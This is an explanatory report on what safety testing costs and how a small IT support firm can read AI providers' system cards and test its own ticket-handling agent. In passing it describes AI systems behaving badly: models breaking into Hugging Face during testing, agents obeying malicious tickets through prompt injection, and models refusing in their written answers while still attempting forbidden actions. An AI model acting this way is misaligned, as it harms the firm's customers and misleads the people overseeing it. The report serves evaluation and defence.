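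Trials without a laboratory can give quite different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biosecurity-related problems, allowed up to 13 hours for the longest, and found that AI helped substantially. AI evidently helps more with solving problems on a screen than with handling cells. The support firm can largely ignore this gap, because an intruder's work is done on a computer.

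In a trial of its own, the firm would ask two groups to get the payroll file off the practice network, and only one group could file tickets with the agent. The number of people it needs in each group is roughly

*n* ≈ 8.6 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates without and with the agent. The 8.6 comes from accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing a real effect. With the rates that Hong and colleagues planned for, the formula gives 73, close to the 75 they aimed for.

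| Success without the agent | Success with it | People needed in total | Pay at $400 a day each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 44 | $17,600 |
| 20% | 40% | 172 | $68,800 |
| 20% | 30% | about 640 | about $256,000 |

The $40,000 trial in the budget is therefore likely to detect an effect only if the agent triples an intruder's chances of success. If its 44 participants show no difference, the agent could still raise success from 20% to 30%, which would matter a good deal to the firm's customers.

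A smaller study can still be useful if the firm doesn't treat it as a measurement. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a given peptide. Hong and colleagues classify it as a pilot with ten or fewer participants. Besides counting successes, the researchers recorded how people used the AI, the internet, the equipment and one another's help. For $2,000 in pay, the support firm could watch five people attack its agent for a day and learn which tricks outsiders try.

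### What money alone doesn't buy

METR thinks the main barrier to more trials is a shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can run the operation, and that cost matters less. For instance, someone has to spot the wrong advice a model gave in hundreds of pages of chat. Hong and colleagues drew on advisers in virology, biosecurity and national security, plus a separate committee to judge who had taken part fully enough to count. The support firm has one advantage, because its own staff know how help desks get fooled, but none of them could judge an answer about viruses, and buying more tokens wouldn't change that.

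To avoid producing hazardous material, Hong and colleagues chose tasks whose products couldn't be combined into anything dangerous, used a harmless virus, and had the plan reviewed by an ethics board and a biosafety committee. A hard cyber test needs software flaws that nobody has disclosed, because a published flaw may be in the model's training data. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the governments of Russia and North Korea. Even at $50,000, one flaw would cost more than the firm's whole level-two budget. The buyer must also keep the flaw secret and secure, while everyone who runs the affected software remains exposed.

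The support firm needs a secure place to test. Axios also reports that OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face on their own during safety testing. The firm's practice network should therefore have no internet access except to the provider's API, and should contain no passwords that work on customers' machines. This costs little, but someone has to set up the network properly and check it before every test.

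**Human baselines.** A firm can learn little about danger from a score of 15 tasks out of 40 unless it knows how many a person would solve without the agent. Measuring this takes experts' time. For RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, METR collected 71 attempts by human experts, each limited to eight hours, for a total of up to 568 hours.

**Time and access.** Some professional evaluators told Axios that they now get days with a new model before release instead of weeks. Several testers often share one rate-limited connection, so they reach its cap before they can finish a large test. At 50 requests a minute, 1,000 agent runs of 30 steps take ten hours. If four teams share that limit equally, each team needs 40 hours. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, says these problems arise because companies grant access voluntarily and evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. A paying customer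 like the support firm has no release deadline, but it also has rate limits, and on Opus 5.5 refused requests count towards them.

Lower prices don't necessarily make testing easier. When OpenAI cut the API price of its Astra model in November 2026, it also introduced stricter cyber safeguards that it said might constrain some security testing (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates*, 2026).

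Testing costs recur because new models keep coming out. AI companies released four leading models while Hong and colleagues' trial was running. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the cheaper benchmarks that companies can run on every model. It says this makes sense only where a company can still tighten a model's safeguards after release. Even well-funded groups struggle to keep up, and Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* has stopped adding new models for now. For the support firm, rerunning level two costs about $12,000, including $10,000 for tokens and the cost of 25 hours spent reading logs. If it had tested Fable 5 in June 2026, repeating the test for versions 5.1 and 5.2 would have cost another $24,000 by November.

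### Whether small firms can carry a duty to test

The evidence on what tests cost is much better than the evidence on what small firms can afford. Contreras writes that most AI development teams lack dedicated safety expertise and that many organisations may have none. This is plausible, but Contreras asserts it in a paper introducing an automated testing product and gives no figures for firms, staff or budgets. Lawmakers can't use it to work out how many eight-person companies employ a tester or what they spend on one.

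Even without a survey, one can argue that testing duties fall hardest on small firms, because the cost of a test depends on the number of tasks and runs and barely on the size of the company paying. Level two would cost a firm with $1 million in annual revenue 3.3% of that revenue, but would cost a company at the $500 million threshold in California's SB 53 less than 0.01%. A duty to run a trial like Hong and colleagues' would put the smaller firm out of business.

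People usually reply that lawmakers can scale duties to risk, but Williams and colleagues doubt that one set of rules could suit so many different developers, and they would start with voluntary guidance. Exempting every small firm would be simpler, but headcount is a poor measure of danger. A firm of eight people can hold administrator passwords for a hundred companies, while a retailer with thousands of employees may run a chatbot that can only give its opening hours.

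A regulator can't scale testing requirements directly by risk, because it can't know how risky a product is until somebody has tested it. It can instead scale them by things anyone can check without a test, such as which tools the product has, whose machines it reaches and whether a person approves its commands. On that basis, the support firm should have to do something like level two despite its size, but nobody should ask it for level three or a stock of undisclosed flaws unless it can share the cost with other firms. The firm could also spend less by taking permissions away from the agent. Each permission it removes eliminates some of the 100 tasks, and each eliminated task saves about two hours of writing and $100 of runs, plus another $100 at each new release.

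## How to read the provider's own test results

Claude Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token as Fable 5.2, so the support firm is thinking of moving its agent to the cheaper model. Before the tester spends $12,000 rerunning her agent tests, she reads Anthropic's own test results.

A system card is a provider's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which cover several months of its models and argue for an overall level of risk. The one from August 2026 has 186 pages, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Few people at an eight-person firm will read all that, but the tester can pick the handful of claims that matter to her product and ask five questions about each:

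1. Which version of the model did the provider test, and with which safeguards?
2. How hard did the testers try?
3. What threshold did they use?
4. Who outside the company checked the result?
5. How closely does the test resemble our product?

For a support agent, the relevant claims are about cyberattacks and prompt injection (hiding instructions in something the model will read, such as a ticket). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model equals or beats Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in the card. Anthropic sees no indication that Opus 5.5 can develop novel offensive capabilities. The card also reports that Opus 5.5 does about as well as the older Opus 5, or better, on every prompt-injection test.

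### Results before and after safeguards

Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 in several forms, and their results answer different questions.

| What Anthropic tested | What the result tells a deployer | Example from the Opus 5.5 card |
|---|---|---|
| A "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training | What the model could do if its training to refuse failed | It ran a simulated covert influence campaign better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 |
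| The model as an agent, without the extra safeguards used in production | What the model agrees to do when no filter steps in | It refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared |
| The model's cyber safeguards | How hard it is to get past them | They are about as robust as Fable 5.1's, and Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak |

A low score measured without safeguards is reassuring whether or not the filters work, because a filter can't add ability. Fable 5 scored zero on the cyber evaluations with safeguards on, and a low score of that kind is reassuring only while the filters work.

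A company whose chatbot only gives opening hours mostly needs the results after safeguards, since they describe the service its users get. The support firm needs both kinds, but it should use the results before safeguards to decide which passwords to give the agent, because the filters may not recognise an intrusion that looks like a repair.

To estimate how often a repair will stall, the firm needs the test results measured after safeguards are applied. Anthropic has temporarily widened the safety margin against jailbreaks on Opus 5.5 while it works on the classifiers' false alarms, so the firm should expect some extra interruptions until that work is finished.

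The claim that Opus 5.5 equals Mythos 5.1 on cyber tests is more worrying than it first looks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Mythos 5.1 as the same model as Fable 5.1 without Fable's additional safeguards. If the claim is true, the scores probably come from runs without blocking classifiers, and the tester should confirm this in the methods section. She should then plan as if Opus 5.5, the cheaper model, has all of Mythos 5.1's hacking ability if someone bypasses its filters.

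Providers sometimes test one version of a model and apply the results to another. In its GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI (2026) generally treats the standard model's safety results as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, which runs the same underlying model with more parallel computation. OpenAI tests Pro separately where it thinks that setting could materially change the risk. This is a sensible way to save effort, but a company that buys Pro should look for the separate results first.

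Anthropic carries whole judgements over from one model to the next. Its July *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 argues that the model is no more capable overall than Fable 5, which Anthropic had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Three weeks later, the company's August risk report rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low" instead of "very low". The Opus 5.5 card refers readers to that report for that model's alignment rating. A reader who relies on such a rating needs to trace it to its source and check that nobody has revised it since.

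### Effort and thresholds

A finding of "no indication" or "no evidence" is only as strong as the search behind it. The tester should look for the token limit, the number of attempts per task, the tools the model had, and whether the provider's testers used a helpful-only variant. In AISI's tests, a twentyfold larger token budget raised the result from two-hour to 14-hour cyber tasks, so a result reported without its token limit can greatly understate what a model can do. Some of these details may be missing, since Kaur's review of nine safety documents found only one result with exact counts of failures and tests.

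A threshold can also be vaguer than it sounds. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having "CB-1" capabilities, which concern making known chemical or biological weapons, but not "CB-2" capabilities, which concern novel ones. The argument against CB-2 in the card's summary is a comparison:

- Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests.
- It did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1.
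- Those weaknesses limit how far it can replace scarce human experts.

This judgement about what the model still does badly may well be right, but a later model could lose those weaknesses without a dramatic rise in its scores.

Providers also change their thresholds. The August risk report has sections on updated thresholds for automated AI research and novel weapons. Two successive reports that place a model "below the threshold" may therefore use different thresholds.

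Even a clear threshold may be the wrong one for a deployer. Anthropic looked for *novel* offensive capabilities, but someone who controls an agent with administrator passwords can do harm with ordinary commands, for example by copying a payroll file. The support agent could do serious damage at every one of the firm's customers even if everything in the card is accurate.

### Outside checks and the tested setting

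Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two external evaluators that tested the model before release, Frontier Design and METR. METR's part was narrow, though a buyer could easily read the list as a general endorsement. METR (2026) wanted to know whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. It had API access over ten business days and used five tasks, including a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

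METR did not assess the model's alignment or try to verify that Anthropic had complied with any threshold. Its work is therefore not evidence for the cyber claims that matter to the support firm. The tester should identify which claim each outside evaluator checked, and treat the remaining claims as resting on the provider's word alone.

Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent in Claude Code, its programming tool, and in tasks where the model operates a computer. Both settings resemble the support agent's much more than a chat test does. But a programmer using Claude Code usually gives the instructions herself, while the support agent takes them from anyone who can file a ticket.

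Small differences in how a model is deployed can change its test results. Opus 5 handled harmful requests better in Anthropic's own app, claude.ai, than through the API without a system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions to the model). The support firm uses the API with its own system prompt, so neither result describes its agent.

According to the summary of the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic found the model more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions, despite its good prompt-injection results. The tester should look up these instructions in the full card and model her first new test tickets on them.

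### What providers have to disclose

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model has to give documentation to companies that build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation must let them understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own duties under the Act. An annex sets the minimum contents:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the provider's usage rules
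- the release date, the architecture and the number of parameters
- the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- what a company needs in order to integrate the model
- the type and origin of the training data

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. The support firm counts as a downstream provider, so it can ask for this documentation if it sells its agent in the EU.

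The list doesn't include results of dangerous-capability tests. Providers of models with systemic risk have to document their evaluations and the results for the EU's AI Office, but not for customers.

The EU's code of practice, a voluntary way for model providers to show that they comply, gives deployers a little more information. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Signatories promise to answer a downstream company's request for information within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances. They also send the AI Office a full safety report on each model with systemic risk, but they promise to publish a summary only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may leave out sensitive commercial information.

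California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives the public more information about tests. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. One with revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers can put all this in the system card. They may redact trade secrets and information whose disclosure would endanger security, but must describe, as far as they can, what kind of material they removed and why. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

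*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to manage their risks and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to check. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. The checking is the less developed part, since the report says California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing models.

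Neither law entitles the support firm to the test prompts, the transcripts or the token limits. Providers don't have to run a test that resembles a help desk, or tell the firm how often their classifiers miss an attack or block a harmless repair. The firm can still ask Anthropic about all of this when it requests the EU documentation, and at worst Anthropic will decline to answer.

### How Anthropic's risk reports have held up

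Some of the best evidence on whether provider reports are accurate comes from METR's reviews of Anthropic's claims about AI research. Those claims matter little to a help desk, but the reviews are unusual because outsiders could compare a public claim with the private evidence.

The dispute concerns an early-warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the two conditions for crossing it: the company must observe, or expect to observe, AI capabilities advancing twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must be a plausible cause of the acceleration.

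Anthropic addressed the question in a February 2026 risk report. In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey on how people used its models, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that the research might accelerate substantially before AI fully automated it.

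In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it at less than twofold. The private version, which METR could read, was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

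METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

METR published its own estimate on the same day, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises. METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't surprise it. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On Anthropic's benchmark index, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to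 1.4.

With that much uncertainty, nobody can show that Anthropic's August statement was false, but it was misleading because readers couldn't see how close the estimate was to the threshold. In the Opus 5.5 card in September, Anthropic repeated that its internal measures did not show a sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the estimate at the time of that card was at least 1.5. On 10 November, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

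The overall verdict of low catastrophic risk therefore still stood after the review, but the claim to be on the safe side of a threshold no longer held by the end of the autumn. If a provider places its model just under a threshold, a deployer should treat the model as if it had reached that threshold.

Anthropic's reports have also contained a mistake about safeguards. In August the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier and retroactively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons, as ai.rud.is points out. For those months, the results after safeguards overstated the protection from a filter that was partly missing. No customer could have learned this from the published reports, because Anthropic didn't know it either.

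### METR's access and Anthropic's redactions

METR could correct the August claim only because Anthropic gave it access. It had much less access in earlier engagements. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR under older terms, was based on the internal report alone.

| Published in 2026 | What METR had to work with | Anthropic's rights over the text |
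|---|---|---|
| 22 September, on Opus 5.5 | API access over ten business days | Could review and edit it; METR approved the final version |
| 20 October, on misalignment | The internal version of the August risk report | Could veto or redact it; redacted nothing |
| 5 November, on AI research | About 2.5 full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, some 15 interviews and internal data | Could redact non-public information; METR could disclose this and whether its findings depended on it |

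EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes how six METR employees worked in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools.

METR writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said its aim was to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster, which is a respectable reason and also a commercial one. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know which parts of the argument they are taking on trust.

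Risk reports can be published without heavy redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The redactions removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from exceptions that METR noted.

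Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about outside evaluators' independence and the state of their science. METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic, but it uses free tokens from the companies it assesses and needs their permission for future access. It criticized both the February and the August report, which suggests that this dependence hasn't kept it from speaking out. But METR's work on Anthropic can't show how accurate other providers' reports are, and none of that work tested a claim about cyber safeguards.

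### Model cards for downloadable models

The firm also uses Gemma 4, a downloadable model, to debug its test tasks. Downloadable models come with a different kind of document. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, this is the model card, a description page that the developer fills in. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the site's 500 most-downloaded models.

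Nearly all the models (498) had a card, and 376 had a safety-specific field. Only 106 cards mentioned an acceptable-use policy. How much a card contained about safety depended mainly on who made the model. Meta's and Google's cards mentioned safety topics more often than those for Alibaba's Qwen models. The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in safety content.

Counting keywords shows whether a card mentions a risk, not whether anyone tested for it. More seriously, Chae and colleagues found that many safety sections offer a disclaimer such as "may generate harmful content" without describing a test method, any observed failures or the attacks under which safety breaks down. Such a disclaimer doesn't help a reader answer any of the five questions.

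Cards also rarely disclose which other models shaped the one they describe, for instance by generating its training data. A deployer then can't tell where the model's refusal behavior comes from or what flaws it may have inherited. Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that would cover a model's ancestry, the origin of its safety training, and tests under realistic misuse.

The law also helps deployers less here. Chae and colleagues note that the EU's and California's rules on disclosing safety risks apply mainly to models above very high training-compute thresholds. The AI Act also exempts providers of free and open-source models from documenting them for downstream companies, unless the models pose systemic risk.

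A firm that downloads a model can make up for a poor model card by testing the model without any provider's filter. A firm that uses Opus 5.5 has a long and detailed card but very few ways to check it.

### How far to rely on the provider

The support firm should rely on Anthropic's results over its own when judging what the underlying model can do. Anthropic can test without classifiers, use variants with reduced safety training, examine the model's internals, and pay specialists in subjects nobody at the firm understands. If the agent fails an intrusion task that Anthropic reports the model can do, the failure reflects the limits of the firm's test rather than the model's.

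Anthropic also has a large stake in the results. A dangerous result can delay a release, force the company to add filters that annoy customers, or restrict who may buy the model. Readers therefore have reason to trust its admissions more than its reassurances. A company that sells agents gains nothing by reporting that its new model refused malicious requests less often than any other model it compared, so a deployer can take that result nearly at face value. The claim that safeguards are "comparably robust" deserves more caution, especially if no outsider has tested them.

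The tester can fit what she needs from the card on one page. For each claim, she writes down the version, the safeguards, the threshold and the outside evaluator, and leaves a blank for any she can't find. For Opus 5.5, she would start by assuming that the model knows how to carry out an intrusion, that it will sometimes obey a malicious ticket, and that Anthropic's filters will catch some of the results. She can't learn from the card what the agent will do with an administrator password on a customer's network, because Anthropic has never seen the agent.

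## How to test the product built on the model

The support firm can learn far more about its agent than Anthropic can, because it has the agent's instructions, passwords and logs. The agent can also fail in ways that Fable 5.2 alone can't. In *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the AI Verify Foundation points out that a product has to meet the standards of a particular setting, and that every data source or system connected to the model adds a possible point of failure.

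Some of the most practical advice on testing products comes from a Singapore government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The firm can base its tests on IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), which draws on real tests by more than 30 companies. The kit leaves agents to later editions, so the firm has to adapt the steps for them.

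### The procedure

1. List what the product can reach and change. For the support agent, that means every tool, account, password, folder and type of machine, and whether a person has to approve each action.
2. Choose the harms that matter in this use. IMDA weighs severity (who gets hurt, and which other systems the product connects to) against likelihood (for instance, whether anyone reviews the output). The firm picks four: giving data to the wrong person, raising someone's access rights, switching off security software and destroying files.
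3. Write tests for each harm. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wide one. Some tickets should be legitimate, so that an agent that refuses everything doesn't pass.
4. Run the tests end to end. Each ticket enters through the form that customers use and passes through every filter, document search and tool.
5. Check the grader against people.
6. Set the pass mark before the first run, so that nobody can adjust it to fit the results.
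7. Read every failure, find the component that caused it, fix it and test again on new tickets.

IMDA's minimum test sizes will reveal only common failures. By the rule of three, 50 tickets without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 6%. The guide also underestimates how many prompts are needed to detect rare failures. It estimates that roughly 10,000 prompts would detect a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence, but a test of that size would miss such a failure more than a third of the time. Reaching that confidence would take about 92,000 prompts.

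### GovTech's two chatbots

*Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) describes how GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, tested two chatbots before their public release. The team chose three kinds of harm that matter for a government chatbot: undesirable content such as hate speech; unqualified legal, financial or medical advice; and political content. They compiled 1,600 basic prompts, some of them in Singlish, the local form of English. They then used attack templates to turn these into 33,600 intermediate prompts, or 21 for each basic one. The larger set tests resistance to more kinds of attack but covers only the same 1,600 underlying requests.

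The two chatbots responded quite differently because their settings and purposes differed. A model used as a grader detected refusals better than the other methods the team considered. The tests also found problems early enough for the developers to fix them before release. Goh and colleagues give no scores for either chatbot, so outsiders can't tell how safe the chatbots were before or after the fixes.

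The team wanted to measure roughly how well a product resists simple or common attacks by "an average or reasonably knowledgeable user". They advise organisations to focus on concrete, present-day harms, because worries such as existential risk give developers little practical guidance. This is sensible advice for a chatbot that only writes text.

GovTech's pilot leaves out a good deal that the support firm needs to test. It didn't cover conversations in which an attacker builds up to a request over several messages, and it looked for harm in what a chatbot writes rather than in what an agent does. It also wasn't designed for a skilled attacker who keeps trying for a week. The firm should follow GovTech's method but add intrusion to its list of harms. Help with cyberattacks is already a present-day harm, since the best models in AISI's tests could finish cyber tasks that take a skilled person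 about 14 hours. Goh and colleagues see product tests as a complement to the model developer's evaluations, not a replacement.

### Checking the grader

A script can check the agent's commands exactly, but its written replies need judgement, for example on whether a reply gives away a colleague's private details. A second model can grade thousands of replies cheaply, but its mistakes distort the failure rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for this with a smaller set of replies that people have graded too. The correction uses three numbers:

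- *p*, the share of all replies that the grader flags as unsafe
- *q*₁, the share of truly unsafe replies that it flags
- *q*₀, the share of truly safe replies that it clears

The corrected failure rate is

(*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

Suppose the grader flags 120 of 1,000 replies. The firm's staff label 200 other replies by hand and find 100 unsafe and 100 safe. The grader flags 90 of the unsafe ones and clears 95 of the safe ones. The corrected rate of unsafe replies is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.85, or about 8.2% instead of 12%.

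This estimate is still very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5% to 13% under the formula that Lee and colleagues recommend. Most of that width comes from uncertainty about how often the grader flags safe replies, so the firm would narrow the interval most by labelling more safe replies. The firm may also struggle to find 100 unsafe replies, but a deliberately weakened copy of the agent can supply them, as long as the grader makes mistakes on those replies about as often as on real failures.

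At this scale, it is simpler for the tester to read all 120 flagged replies, which takes about two hours. This removes the false alarms, so the only grading errors left are the failures that the grader missed.

### The paired test

The product's failure rate alone doesn't show whether the failures come from the model or from what the firm built around it. In a paired test, the tester sends the same tasks to the bare served model and to the product, then compares the results task by task.

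She writes 100 tickets that ask for something the agent shouldn't do. She gives the bare model each ticket and one sentence asking which command it would run. The product receives each ticket in the usual way and acts on the practice network. In both cases, a script checks for the forbidden command. She runs each ticket ten times each way, with the same effort and fallback settings.

| Ticket | Bare model gives the command | Product tries the command | Difference |
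|---|---|---|---|
| Add a sales employee to the administrators' group | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 | +50 points |
| Switch off the antivirus on a slow laptop | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 | +10 points |
| Forward a colleague's mailbox | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | −20 points |
| Average of all 100 tickets | 12% | 21% | +9 points |

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for judging whether such a difference could be chance. The standard error is the standard deviation of the differences, divided by the square root of the number of tickets. If the 100 differences have a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error is 30/√100 = 3 points, and the 95% confidence interval is

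9 ± 1.96 × 3, or about 3 to 15 points.

So the firm's additions have probably made the forbidden commands more likely. Comparing only the two averages would give a wider interval, roughly 0 to 18 points for typical figures. Pairing the results by ticket narrows the interval by removing the variation between tickets, some of which tend to elicit forbidden commands from both versions and others from neither.

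Even 100 tickets is a small sample for this formula. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that such intervals are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred tasks, so the tester shouldn't put much weight on the exact lower end of 3 points. The paper recommends a paired Bayesian method for samples this small. For the basic comparison, she can use *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a Python library that calculates a paired difference and its interval from a table of results.

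Adding tickets would help more than running each one more times. In Miller's example, where the tasks range evenly from very easy to very hard, running each task six times instead of once cuts the variance by five ninths, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

The tester can't tell from the 9-point difference which component caused it. The product can take up to 30 steps while the bare model answers once, so the extra steps may explain part of the difference. Anthropic's classifiers may also block a bare request for a suspicious command but allow the same request when it looks like part of a repair. IMDA recommends removing one component at a time, so the tester could run the product without its repair manuals, then without the firm's instructions. At $10 a run, each extra version costs about $10,000 for the full set, so she should start with the component she suspects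 most.

The firm can also use the paired test to decide whether the product passes. IMDA thinks it reasonable to expect a product to be at least as safe as the model underneath it. If the firm decides beforehand to accept an increase of no more than 5 points, it should require the whole interval to lie below 5. Otherwise, a product could pass just because the test was too small. With 20 tickets and the same average, the interval would run from −4 to 22 points. The difference would no longer be statistically significant, but the product could still be 22 points worse than the bare model.

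For severe or irreversible harms, IMDA recommends a pass mark of zero failures. GovTech's testing service, Litmus, requires 95% safe responses by default, which would allow 80 failures on 1,600 prompts, but even one failure on a high-stakes topic calls for investigation.

### How instructions, documents and tools change behaviour

Published experiments suggest that the firm's invented result is quite plausible.

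**Retrieved documents.** *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested eight downloadable models on harmful requests accompanied by real web pages on the same subject. Even pages that argued against the behaviour or warned of its dangers raised harmful compliance by 25% on average, compared with no page. The harmful details came from the model, not the page. On a scale from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), answers averaged 2.66 when the model fetched the page with a tool and 2.47 when the researchers pasted the same text into the prompt. The model that graded the answers agreed with human graders almost as well as the human graders agreed with each other.

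Part of the increase may come from wording, because the requests with a page also included an instruction to base the answer on its content. Still, the support agent similarly looks up an article on the subject of a ticket before acting, so an article that warns against switching off the antivirus might make the agent more willing to switch it off.

**Instructions.** In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models simulated tools and tried to talk them into forbidden actions in six fields, including the management of computer systems. They changed only the end of the system prompt. One version told the model to check that an action was authorised, and another encouraged it to use its tools freely. The table shows how often three of the models attempted no forbidden action.

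| Model | Neutral instructions | Told to check authorisation | Encouraged to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |

Adding an instruction such as "use all available tools to give a complete answer" to make an agent more helpful can also make it less safe. DeepSeek instead became safer, mainly because it used its tools less when encouraged to use them. Not using tools also largely explains why Claude was the safest of the six models. When they did call at least one tool, all six were unsafe at similar rates.

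Cartagena and Teixeira also found that, even with the cautious instructions, models refused in their written answers but still attempted the forbidden action in 219 cases. If the support firm graded only its agent's replies, it would count such cases as successes.

Adding a safety warning to the system prompt doesn't always help. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports that a standard warning lowered the average share of harmful requests accepted by four small models from 68% to 62%, but raised one model's share from 67% to 82%. Putting the restriction in the tool's description lowered the rate for all four.

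**Scaffolding.** *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared six leading models on their own and inside three kinds of scaffolding, using 60,112 scored answers. Two kinds changed the average safety score by less than two points. The third, which splits a task among several copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points. The averages hid large differences between models. On a test of flattery, the third kind made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better.

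Some of the apparent loss of safety came from how it was measured. The scaffolding dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions before passing them on, and switching between multiple-choice and open questions changed scores by about 5 to 20 points even without scaffolding. In a paired test, the firm should therefore keep the task and the scoring as similar as possible for both versions. The script that looks for one forbidden command in both is a reasonable way to do this.

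Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards, as the experiment with harmless training data showed. A firm can't predict the effect of its own additions from any of these results, so it has to test the combination it sells. That needn't cost much. Cartagena and Teixeira's 17,496 planned runs cost about $120 in API fees, because each run was short and the tools were simulated.

### Tests from real tickets

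Tickets that a tester invents may not resemble the ones customers send. OpenAI's replay method avoids this problem by having a new model respond to real conversations that users had with an older one. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI found that predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, though some individual predictions had large errors.

Replays also look much less like tests. The researchers showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each type of conventional test as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rates for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates for real ones on this and two other measures of test awareness.

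The largest errors came mostly from differences between the replay environment and the real one. Williams and colleagues estimate that a perfect copy of the environment would have reduced the largest error for GPT-5.4 from a factor of 21 to about 2.5.

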